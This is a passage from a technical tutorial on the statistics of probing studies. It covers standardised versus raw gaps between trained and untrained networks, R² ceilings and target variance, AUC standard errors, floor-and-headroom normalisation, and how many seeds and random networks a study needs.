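Targets B and C have similar standardised gaps, 0.5 and 0.67, but very different raw intervals: −0.01 to 0.03 for B and −0.22 to 0.42 for C. If a gap of 0.05 in R² would matter to the researcher, the data rule it out for B but not for C. Dividing by the spread hides this difference, because C's spread is 7.5 times as large as B's.

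The opposite problem arises when the untrained spread is tiny. If untrained networks average 97.00% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, and trained ones average 97.20%, the standardised gap is 10, but the trained networks get only 20 more items right out of 10,000. Scores close to their maximum often have a small spread because they have little room to vary.

Even when a gap is large relative to the seed spread, its direction can be uncertain. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the trained networks' lead in the brain area IT was at least 2.5 times the standard deviations across seeds, but the interval from resampling the test images included zero.

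If every untrained network gets the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined, so only the raw gap is usable.

Cohen's conventional labels for effect sizes (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) don't help either. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis* (2019) cautions that they may not suit fields outside the behavioural sciences. Cohen had differences between people in mind, and people usually vary much more than repeated runs of one training recipe.

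*LION-DG* applies Cohen's labels to differences between seeds and reports that every significant method had a large effect, above 1.0. This is less informative than it sounds, because with only a few seeds per group, any significant result will count as large. The study's table for two of its methods lists three seeds each. With three seeds per group, Welch's test can't reach significance at the 5% level unless d exceeds about 2.3, and with five the minimum is about 1.5.

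### Why 25 standard deviations is not a p-value

In the place-coordinates experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the final layers of pretrained Pythia scored about 25 standard deviations above 100 networks with random blocks. The paper writes this as Z ≈ 25. For a normal distribution, the probability of a value that far above the mean is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. It would be a mistake to report that number, as the same observation gives very different probabilities under different assumptions:

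| Assumption about the untrained scores | Probability of a score at least this high |
|---|---|
| Normal, with mean and standard deviation known exactly | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ |
| Normal, with both estimated from 100 networks | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Any shape, with mean and standard deviation known exactly | at most 0.0016 |
| Monte Carlo p-value from 100 networks | 0.0099 |

The second row uses the single-case t-test, and the third uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability to at most 1/(1 + Z²) for any distribution. A hundred networks may show that the middle of the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, but they give almost no information about events rarer than one in a hundred. Z = 25 is therefore useful for describing distance, but the p-value should come from the count.

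The same experiment shows how much a large Z depends on the baseline. The word embeddings alone reached Z ≈ 100 against random guessing. The networks with random blocks kept those embeddings, so the trained blocks contributed nothing to this larger Z. It was about four times the Z measured against random blocks, but the raw gap was not necessarily four times as large, because the two ratios have different denominators.

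### The Nanopath audit

The audit of random networks in *Nanopath*, the pathology benchmark, shows both the strengths and weaknesses of these units. It compares three seeds from each of two training recipes with the ten random encoders, which averaged 0.4731 overall with a standard deviation of 0.0028.

| Recipe | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation | Gap over random | Divided by untrained spread | Divided by trained spread |
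|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.6186 | 0.0023 | 0.146 | 52 | 62 |
| Robust-norm | 0.6455 | 0.0004 | 0.172 | 62 | 394 |

The robust-norm recipe's raw gap is only 18% larger than the main recipe's, but it is more than six times as large when each gap is divided by the standard deviation of the trained networks' scores. The difference comes from a standard deviation estimated from three scores. If scores are normally distributed, two equally variable recipes would produce estimates at least this far apart about 7% of the time, so the audit doesn't establish that the robust-norm recipe varies less.

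The benchmark also compares 20 trained encoders, each of which beat the best random one by at least 0.118. Seven of them, the six *Nanopath* models and the ordinary DINOv2-S, have the same architecture as the random networks, the small DINOv2 design with about 22 million parameters. The other 13 have different designs, some with about a billion parameters. Since wider random networks can score higher on probes, a fair baseline for those 13 would use random weights in their own architectures.

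This doesn't affect the minimum of 0.118, because the encoder closest to the random networks was DINOv2-S itself, at 0.594. But even the models with matching backbones don't all use the same readout. Robust-norm, for example, joins features from five blocks of the network, so its baseline should apply the same readout to random weights.

The separation on the overall score also hides weak individual probes. The table lists the random encoders' results for each component, and its last column expresses the same raw gap, 0.03, in standard deviations of the untrained encoders' scores.

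| Component | Random mean | Random standard deviation | A gap of 0.03 in these units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue classification | 0.371 | 0.0026 | 11.5 |
| Segmentation | 0.513 | 0.0047 | 6.4 |
| Disease progression | 0.668 | 0.0085 | 3.5 |
| Mutation | 0.550 | 0.0038 | 7.9 |
| Survival | 0.599 | 0.0076 | 3.9 |
| Robustness | 0.271 | 0.0071 | 4.2 |
| Overall | 0.473 | 0.0028 | 10.7 |

The progression score is an AUC, so chance is 0.5, and random encoders beat it by about 20 of their own standard deviations. *Nanopath* suggests that these encoders may pick up simple image statistics or shortcuts in the patient groups, but has not distinguished between these explanations. The progression task has only 90 slides, and slides from one patient may appear in both the training and test data. A trained encoder with a high progression score could benefit from the same weaknesses.

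Averaging the components also changes the unit, because much of their random variation cancels. The overall score has a smaller standard deviation than every component except classification, so the same raw improvement, measured in standard deviations, is three times as large on the overall score as on progression.

### What to report

Standardised gaps make it possible to compare results measured on different scales. Medical researchers use them to combine studies that measured the same outcome with different questionnaires, and probing studies similarly report accuracy, R² or code length. A gap of 2 accuracy points and a gap of 0.05 in R² have no common scale until each is divided by a standard deviation. Using the standard deviation across untrained networks also makes the result easy to interpret, as it shows how far a trained network lies outside the usual untrained range for its architecture.

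The drawback is that the size of the unit differs between targets, so ranking targets by standardised gap can amount to ranking them by how little untrained networks vary. The unit also depends on choices unrelated to training. For example, fitting more probes per network and averaging their scores reduces the spread across untrained networks, which increases the standardised gap. The raw gap is the better measure of how much training improved a probe score, while the standardised gap better shows how unusual the trained score is, provided that it is based on enough untrained networks.

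Both fit on one line, together with everything a reader needs to recalculate them. For the running example, with Hedges' correction applied to the last column:

| Target | Raw gap in R² (95% Welch interval) | Trained mean ± SD (k = 3) | Untrained mean ± SD (B = 20) | Gap in untrained SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 7.2 |
| B | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.48 |
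| C | 0.10 (−0.22 to 0.42) | 0.20 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.15 | 0.64 |

Reporting both standard deviations lets readers check the arithmetic. The means and standard deviations in the droplet study reproduce its reported gap of 13.2. The same formula gives 1.2 for the R² values, 0.748 ± 0.142 and 0.868 ± 0.010, but the study's table lists 0.6.

A note under the table should state what the standard deviations cover. *OCCAM* (2026), which models gene activity in single cells, is a good example. It trained each model with five seeds, tested every seed on the same five data splits and averaged over the splits before calculating the standard deviation across seeds. It warns that the resulting 25 evaluations are not 25 independent training runs, and that its standard deviations are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests.

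## How the variance of the target limits what a probe can show

Target variance is how much the quantity a probe predicts varies over the probing dataset. Researchers can calculate it from the labels alone, whereas the untrained spread measures how much probe scores vary across random networks, so calculating it requires running those networks. A target that barely varies changes the scores of every network, which also changes the untrained spread and the gap between trained and untrained scores.

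### A ceiling on R²

Suppose that nothing in the input can predict part of the target, for instance because of measurement error, and that this part has variance σ². Even a perfect probe on a perfect representation then has a mean squared error of σ², so the best possible score is

R²max = 1 − σ² / Var(T)

where Var(T) is the target variance. With σ² = 1 the limits are as follows.

| Target variance | Smallest possible squared error | Best possible R² |
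|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The best probe makes the same errors in every row of the table. A researcher can accidentally reduce the target's variance, and so end up in a lower row, for example by keeping only sentences of similar length when the target is parse-tree depth.

Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, derived this limit for laboratory data by asking how well the true function behind the labels would score against noisy measurements of them. They applied it to the temperature at which an enzyme works best. The standard deviation was 7.84 °C across repeated measurements of the same enzyme and 16.32 °C across the 5,343 enzymes in their dataset, which gives a ceiling of 0.77. Their best model reached 0.42. When they added the temperature at which the source organism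 grows, known for 2,917 of the enzymes, the best score rose to 0.56 against a ceiling of 0.79. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from missing information rather than noise.

Removing doubtful measurements lowered the noise to 7.22 °C and raised the ceiling from 0.79 to 0.86. By the formula, the lower noise alone would have raised the ceiling only to about 0.82, so the remaining enzymes probably also varied more.

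An older method estimated the ceiling by using a second measurement as the prediction of the first. It gives 1 − 2σ²/Var(T), because both measurements contain noise. In simulations by Li, Zrimec and colleagues, some models scored above this estimate. Agreement between two human annotators can understate the ceiling of a probing target in the same way.

The ceiling applies to both trained and untrained networks, so it also narrows the gap between them. Suppose probes on trained networks recover 90% of the predictable part of the target's variance. Probes on untrained networks recover 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between random initialisations. Refitting a probe adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in R², and σ² is 1 as before.

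| | Target variance 10 | Target variance 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained R² | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Untrained R² | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Raw gap | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Untrained spread | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| Standardised gap | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Training changed the networks by the same amount in both columns. The real differences between random networks shrink with the ceiling, but the refitting noise doesn't, so the standardised gap halves. The actual drop would probably be larger, because a probe has more noise to overfit when most of the target is unpredictable.

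### Why R² becomes unstable

R² divides the squared error by the target's total variation in the test set, so the same change in error moves R² more when the target varies less. A change of 0.1 in mean squared error moves R² by 0.01 if the target variance is 10, and by 0.08 if it is 1.25.

Li, Zrimec and colleagues also give a variance for the best possible R² on m test items:

[2m(m − 2) / ((m − 3)²(m − 5))] × (σ² / Var(T))²

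With 200 test items and σ² = 1, the standard deviation is 0.010 when the target variance is 10 and 0.082 when it is 1.25. The 0.082 is too high, because label noise also adds to the total variation and partly cancels in the ratio. Correcting for this gives about 0.05, still five times the value for a target variance of 10.

The problem is worse if most of the variation comes from a few items. For example, if 198 of 200 test items have a target value of 0 and the other two have a value of 10, the total variation is 198. A probe with an average squared error of 0.5 per item has a total error of 100 and an R² of 0.49. If the random split had put only one of the items with a value of 10 in the test set, the total variation would be 99.5, and the same average error would give an R² just below zero.

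If neither unusual item were in the test set, the target would be constant and R² would be undefined. A widely used Python function, scikit-learn's r2_score, still returns a score by default. According to its reference page, *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, it gives 1.0 for perfect predictions of a constant target and 0.0 for any others. If every network shares that test set and no prediction is perfect, they will all score exactly 0.0. This looks like an exact tie between trained and untrained networks, but it gives no information about either. Setting the option force_finite to False turns the substitution off.

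### Yes-or-no targets and rare classes

A yes-or-no target that is "yes" for a share p of the items has variance p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 when the classes are equal and 0.0099 when 1% of the items are "yes". In the second case, a probe that always predicts "no" has 99% accuracy, so no representation can improve on it by more than one percentage point.

AUC avoids this problem, because always giving the same answer scores 0.5 whatever the class sizes. Its precision, however, depends mainly on the rarer class. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error for an AUC of θ with n₁ "yes" items and n₀ "no" items:

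SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random "yes" items both rank above a random "no" item, and Q₂ is the probability that one random "yes" item ranks above two random "no" items. If we assume a convenient distribution for the scores, Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

For an AUC of 0.7, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. With 20 "yes" items among 2,000, the top of the fraction is

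0.21 + 19 × 0.0485 + 1,979 × 0.0865 ≈ 172.3

Dividing by 20 × 1,980 and taking the square root gives 0.066. Other class sizes give the following results.

| "Yes" items | "No" items | Standard error of an AUC of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 19,980 | 0.066 |

The 95% interval for an AUC of 0.70 is roughly 0.68 to 0.72 with equal classes and 0.57 to 0.83 with 20 "yes" items. Adding 18,000 more "no" items barely changes the wider interval. AUC is the average share of "no" items that each "yes" item outranks, so with 20 "yes" items, each one determines a twentieth of the score, however many "no" items there are.

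The standard error is itself less reliable when a class is very small. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with a method that uses the full ranking, on 40 drug discovery datasets. The two methods agreed closely overall and differed most on the datasets with the fewest active molecules (8 and 16).

These standard errors are for a single AUC. When two networks are tested on the same items, some of the error cancels in the difference between their AUCs. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.2) times that of one AUC, or 0.042 with 20 "yes" items.

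### Agents that visit different states

Target variance is the same for every network if they all process the same dataset. Agents may each process different data, because their actions determine what they observe. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two sources of variation between agents: their random starting weights and the data each one encounters. A probing study that records each agent's own episodes mixes these two sources.

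Untrained agents don't sample the environment evenly either. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) finds that an agent whose policy network has fixed random weights tends to follow a "ballistic" path, moving in one direction instead of wandering. Its working hypothesis is that the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights shape which states the agent reaches.

Suppose a probe's target is the number of steps since the start of an episode. A trained agent reaches its goal in 20 steps, while an untrained one never finds it and runs to a limit of 100. If the recorded steps are spread evenly, the target variance is about 33 for the trained agent and 833 for the untrained one. If both probes have a mean squared error of 25, a typical error of five steps, R² is 0.25 for the trained agent and 0.97 for the untrained one. The two probes are equally accurate in steps, but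 comparing R² alone would suggest that training removed most of the information about time.

The target can also vary more for the trained agent. If an untrained agent gets stuck against a wall, its distance from the goal will vary little, while a trained agent's distance will vary a lot. With σ² = 1 and target variances of 1.25 and 10, perfect probes would score 0.20 and 0.90, and the gap of 0.70 would reflect only where the agents had been.

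The remedy is a common probing dataset. The researcher records a set of episodes once and feeds the same observations to every network, ignoring the actions that the network would have chosen. Networks with memory need each episode in order from the beginning, because their activations depend on what came before. A network that receives its previous action as an input should get the recorded action. Both groups then have the same target variance, and the gap in R² is simply

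gap = (mean squared error of untrained − mean squared error of trained) / Var(T)

The source of the episodes still matters, because trained agents may rarely enter the states where an untrained agent gets stuck, and untrained agents may rarely reach the goal. Mixing episodes from both usually gives the target more variance, but each network is then tested on some sequences that it would never have produced itself. Reporting the scores separately for each source would show whether the result depends on those sequences.

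### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A low ceiling is only one way for a target to leave little room for a difference. If simple features of the input already predict the target well, a high probe score doesn't indicate that the network computed anything. *How High Is 0.6?*, which Garg published in October 2026, puts both limits on one scale. The researcher first declares a restricted set of simple inputs, O, and the full input, I. Then

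floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

normalised score = (R² − floor) / headroom

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known, and E denotes an average over the data. The floor is therefore the best R² that any predictor can reach from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best R² from the full input. A normalised score of 0 means that the probe did no better than the best predictor using only the simple inputs, and a score of 1 means that it recovered everything predictable from the full input. If the unpredictable part of the target has a fixed variance σ², the ceiling is 1 − σ²/Var(T), as before.

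A network that has discarded some of the simple inputs can score below the floor, so the floor isn't a lower limit on probe scores, despite its name.

Garg shows that headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose that the target depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, and that the rest of the input, X, provides evidence about Z. The headroom multiplied by Var(T) equals the average variance of the change in the best prediction when X becomes available. That change is small if the target hardly depends on Z, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity, and then the floor rises towards the ceiling. It is also small if X reveals little about Z, which Garg calls weak identification, and then the ceiling falls towards the floor. Each case has its own bound:

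headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

L(O) limits how fast the target can change with Z, M is the largest change in the target that Z can cause, and MI measures how much X reveals about Z beyond what O reveals. A large target variance doesn't guarantee headroom, because O may account for nearly all of that variance.

### The meta-analysis experiment

Garg tested the method on simulated meta-analyses, a task with known limits. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies of the same effect. Each simulated example had 32 studies, and each study reported an effect and a sampling variance vᵢ, which measures how imprecise the reported effect is. The true effects also varied between studies, with a hidden variance h. A good estimate of the overall effect weights each study by 1/(vᵢ + h), so a network has to estimate h from how much the reported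 effects differ.

Garg trained small transformers to predict the overall effect and probed them for h and for the logarithm of the total weight, log Σ 1/(vᵢ + h). The restricted inputs were the sampling variances, and the full input also included the reported effects. Garg then tested the same networks on data in which sampling variance made up a median of 71% of a study's total variance, compared with 31% in training. The table gives means over five seeds for the largest model (794,000 parameters).

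| | Total weight, original data | Total weight, shifted data | Hidden variance, original data | Hidden variance, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Normalised score | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The normalised scores suggest that the representation recovered about the same share of what was available, and that the new data contained less information about the targets. The small rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is well within the variation between seeds, whose standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.08. The raw scores alone would suggest that the representation got much worse. Most of the lost headroom came from the falling ceiling, which is weak identification.

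The network's prediction error rose twelvefold under the shift, so its stable normalised score doesn't mean that it coped well. Its error also rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal method that knows the hidden variance. Some of this relative increase was unavoidable, since the network has to estimate the variance, but the experiment doesn't separate that part from a failure to use the information well.

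Probes with very different raw scores can also recover similar shares of the headroom. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on sequencing depth, or how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. On one dataset R² was 0.81, but sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60, and the probe recovered 57% of the headroom. On another dataset R² was 0.57, the floor was 0.13, and the probe recovered 52%.

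### Four language-model studies reconsidered

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known probing studies, using only the text or moves that the models had received. For places, the floor came from short letter sequences in the name. For Othello, it came from a record of who had placed a disc on each square and when, ignoring later flips. For true and false statements and for conversations with users, it came from the wording.

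| Target | Floor | Probe score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −0.17 and 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training the probe on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
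| Age of the user | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The scores for places are R² values, and the rest are accuracies. The paired R² values come from Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The spelling of a place's name reveals a lot about where in the world it is, but the models contain much more information about location than spelling provides. In New York City, many names include a borough or a number, and the larger model's score falls within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. These scores can't settle whether larger models form a map of the city, as the original study suggested they might.

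In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that lie between the new disc and another of the player's own. The linear probe for black and white did worse than a record of placements that ignores flips, but a linear probe with labels relative to the player about to move recovered nearly all of what the flips add. Garg also found that a nonlinear probe for black and white reached an accuracy of 0.89, or 45% of the headroom between the placement record and perfect accuracy. That share may be much too low, because these probes had fewer training positions than the original ones. The original study's nonlinear probe got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the seventh layer, which would be about 90% of the same headroom.

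In classifying statements as true or false, a floor that used only their wording scored 0.97 to 0.99 within the two datasets of number comparisons, so high probe scores there mean little. Transfer to a different kind of statement is more convincing, because the wording cues don't carry over and sometimes reverse. A floor trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, and Garg didn't calculate a normalised score for that case.

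The conversations came from language models playing users of a given age, gender, education or social status, and the wording revealed these attributes. Across the four attributes the headroom was only 0.02 to 0.08, so normalised scores ranged from −1.17 to 0.27. With a headroom of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the probe score changes the normalised score by 0.5. R² is unstable in the same way when the target variance is small. Garg relies on the raw comparison here.

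Except in simulations, the researcher has to estimate the floor and ceiling by fitting predictors, and underestimating either one inflates the normalised score. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for places, truth or user attributes and set it to 1, which makes positive normalised scores too low. For Othello, 1 is exact because the moves determine the board. The floor also depends on which simple inputs the predictor uses. The Othello floor for black and white was 0.62 with only the move number and the square's position, and 0.80 with the full record of placements. Adding a rough guess at the flips would have raised it further.

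### The floor and the untrained distribution

The floor measures how much the surface of the input reveals about the target, while the untrained distribution measures how much a probe can read from the architecture before training. A network can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Garg didn't compare the language models with untrained versions.

The Othello results contain a likely example. At the first layer in the original study, linear probes scored slightly higher on the network trained on championship games than on a random one, but both scores were below Garg's floor of 80%, though this comparison is rough because Garg used different games. The swapped-word task of Conneau and colleagues showed the opposite pattern. The trained encoder scored far higher than averaged word vectors, a natural floor for that task, but only tied with an untrained encoder.

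The two baselines also lead to different units. If trained and untrained networks share a dataset, and so a floor and a ceiling, the difference between their mean normalised scores is

gap / headroom

A gap of 0.10 is 12% of the headroom in Garg's original meta-analysis data and 27% after the shift. Expressing scores as fractions of the headroom doesn't change the standardised gap, because it divides the gap and the spread of the untrained networks' scores by the same number. The headroom is therefore needed to tell whether a gap of five standard deviations is a large or a tiny part of what was possible.

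### Ties and separations on a target that barely varies

When the target variance or the headroom is small, similar scores for trained and untrained networks may not be evidence that the networks encode the target equally well. If the floor is 0.17 and the ceiling is 0.20, a network that had learned everything about the target would beat the simple inputs by only 0.03. Unstable scores can hide even a large difference. In the running example, the scores for target C have a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. A low-variance target can produce a spread this wide, but so can other causes. Hanley and McNeil similarly warn that when a small diagnostic study finds no difference, there is still a real possibility that one exists.

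A clear separation between trained and untrained networks can also mislead, because it may come from only one or two test items. Suppose the test set has 20 "yes" items, two of which are near-copies of a sentence in the probe's training data. Probes on untrained networks rank both in the middle of the "no" items, and probes on trained networks rank both above all of them. Each of the two adds 0.5/20 to the AUC, so the gap is 0.05 even if the other 18 items are ranked identically. With an untrained spread of 0.01, that is five standard deviations. Every trained seed repeats the pattern because they all share the test set, so more seeds would only make the result look more secure. Recalculating the gap with each "yes" item left out in turn, and with near-copies left out together, would show whether it depends on one or two of them.

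## How many networks and test items are needed

Even when a target leaves plenty of headroom, a study with too few networks or test items can miss a real difference. The power of a test is the probability of a significant result when the true gap has a given size. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Researchers can calculate both before training any networks if they have a reasonable estimate of how much probe scores vary.

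### The limit of cheap random networks

With k trained seeds, B random initialisations and a large test set, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(σ_T²/k + σ_U²/B)

where σ_T and σ_U are the standard deviations of trained and untrained scores. Suppose both are 0.03 in R².

| Trained seeds (k) | Random initialisations (B) | Standard error | Minimum detectable gap (2.8 × SE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.024 | 0.069 |
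| 3 | 20 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.012 | 0.033 |

With three trained seeds, the standard error cannot fall below 0.03/√3, or about 0.017, however many random networks are used. Adding seven trained seeds reduces the standard error far more than adding 980 random networks.

The 2.8 in the last column comes from the normal distribution. A result is significant at the two-sided 5% level if the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of studies, the observed gap is no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap. For 80% of studies to reach significance, the true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives the power for smaller effects: 50% at 2 standard errors, 17% at 1 and 10% at 0.65.

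### Why the rule is too optimistic with three trained seeds

The table applies the rule to the running example, with three trained seeds and 20 random initialisations. The last two columns were calculated numerically for Welch's test, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that the observed standard deviations are the true ones.

| Target | Standard error | 2.8 × SE | Actual power at that gap | Gap needed for 80% power |
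|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.018 | 0.05 | about 45% | 0.09 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.02 | about 60% | 0.03 |
| C | 0.093 | 0.26 | about 50% | 0.44 |

The rule assumes that the researcher knows the standard error. With only three trained seeds, the gap must be larger to reach significance in Welch's test, typically about 3.8 estimated standard errors on target A instead of 1.96.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates ways of assigning credit to individual steps, calculates the minimum detectable effect for a one-sided t-test with three pairs of training runs. In the comparison where the paired differences had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, it was 12.6 points. The normal approximation would have given 7.9.

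The rank test loses much less power because it doesn't estimate the trained spread. Under the same assumptions, it would detect a gap of 0.05 on target A nearly 80% of the time. That power requires the 20 untrained networks, and a significant result is still weaker evidence about the mean.

All these figures also depend on the standard deviation across trained networks, which was estimated from three scores. For target A, that estimate is so uncertain that the rule's minimum detectable gap could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3.

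### Dividing effort between trained and untrained networks

Rearranging the rule gives the number of trained seeds needed to detect a chosen gap:

k = σ_T² / [(gap/2.8)² − σ_U²/B]

With both standard deviations at 0.03 again, the results are as follows.

| True gap | B = 20 | B = 100 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 22 | 18 |

Adding about two trained seeds to each entry roughly corrects for having to estimate the spread.

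Adding untrained networks barely reduces the number of trained networks needed to detect a gap of 0.05, but at a gap of 0.02, having too few untrained networks greatly increases that number. With B = 20 untrained networks, the uncertainty in their mean accounts for most of the total uncertainty allowable for detecting a gap of 0.02. If σ_U²/B exceeds (gap/2.8)², no number of trained networks is enough.

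For a fixed compute budget, the standard error is smallest when

B/k = (σ_U/σ_T) × √(cost of a trained seed / cost of a random initialisation)

If training one network takes as much compute as running 10,000 random ones, and the two groups vary equally, the best split is 100 random initialisations per trained seed. Beyond a few hundred random initialisations, the gain from adding more is usually too small to matter.

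### Small gaps take many seeds

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of networks needed. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, calculates this for two training methods with n seeds each:

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / gap²

Verma assumes a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, based on the guide's own training runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes 99. With three seeds per method, the same formula gives a minimum detectable gain of 11 points. Comparing trained networks with a very large number of untrained ones removes the factor of 2 from the formula, so about 8, 22 and 49 trained seeds would be enough for the same gains.

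Reducing the variation also lowers the number of networks needed, because n depends on σ². In one of Verma's comparisons, training with 4-bit weights had about a third of the usual standard deviation, so it needed about 7 seeds instead of 56. Probing studies can average over several probe fits and data splits, but this removes only the noise in measuring each network.

Reveron-Fonseca made a similar calculation for the grid-world agents, pairing the two types by seed. It takes 3 seeds to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate, 11 to detect 10 points and 43 to detect 5 points. These counts follow the quadratic rule so closely that they were probably calculated with the normal approximation. If so, the standard deviation of the paired differences is about 11.7 points, and a paired t-test with three seeds would need a true difference of about 38 points, not 20, for 80% power.

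Turning scores into a yes-or-no result requires many more seeds. Reveron-Fonseca would need 93 seeds instead of 11 to detect a 10-point difference in the share of agents that learned the task.

The number of seeds needed also differs between targets. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculated the spread across the 25 MultiBERTs after fine-tuning them on several language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one task and 6.1 on another. By the formula, detecting the same gap would take over 800 times as many seeds on the second task.

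### Pilots tend to underestimate the spread

If no published collection covers the architecture and target, the researcher needs a pilot study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running about ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation of the paired differences, and choosing the smallest improvement that would matter.

A small pilot can easily lead to an experiment that is too small. Knopov and Shvai tested this with a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They drew five runs per method as a pilot, calculated how many runs would give 80% power, and drew that many new runs for the test. The experiments succeeded only 66% of the time in one setting and 60% in another. For two-thirds of the pilots, the calculated number of runs was too low.

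One reason was that a variance estimated from a few runs falls below the true value more often than above it. The other was that the collection contained a minority of seeds with much lower accuracy, and ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. Knopov and Shvai were testing whether two methods were equivalent, which needs a different power formula, but any calculation that starts from a pilot's standard deviation has the same weakness.

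They raised the success rates to 80% and 78% by using the upper 80% confidence limit of the pilot variance instead of the estimate itself. This raised the median number of runs per method from 9 to 14 in one setting and from 24 to 39 in the other. For normally distributed scores, using this limit means multiplying the pilot's standard deviation by 1.6 if the pilot has five trained seeds, or by 2.1 if it has three.

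### Estimating power by simulation

Power formulas usually assume that scores are normally distributed. When a few seeds score very differently from the rest, estimating power by simulation from the actual scores is often more realistic.

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) used one to explain an inconclusive result. They trained image networks on scenes chosen to be difficult and compared their largest errors with those of networks trained by four other methods. On one task, estimating the angles of surfaces, four of the five seeds trained on difficult scenes had a largest error between 19° and 28°, but the fifth reached 44°. Three of the four comparisons on that task were not significant.

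Their simulation estimated how often five seeds would detect a true difference in which the other methods' errors were 1.5 times as large:

1. For each method, divide the five observed errors by their geometric mean. This removes the difference in level between methods but keeps the relative variation between seeds.
2. Draw n of these values with replacement for each of the two methods in a comparison.
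3. Multiply the values for the competing method by 1.5.
4. Apply the two-sided Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 4,000 simulated experiments. The share with a significant result is the estimated power.

Average power across the comparisons with the four competing methods was 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. Nugent and Deng then trained fifteen seeds of their method, and all four comparisons were significant (p ≤ 0.002). Two of the fifteen seeds had errors above 40°, so outliers like the one in the original five recur with this method.

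Probe scores such as R² can be zero or negative, so a probing study should use differences instead of ratios. To simulate a comparison, researchers can subtract each group's mean from its scores, draw k trained and B untrained values with replacement, add the gap of interest to the trained values, and run the test they plan to report. Repeating the simulation with a gap of zero shows whether the test's false-positive rate is close to 5%.

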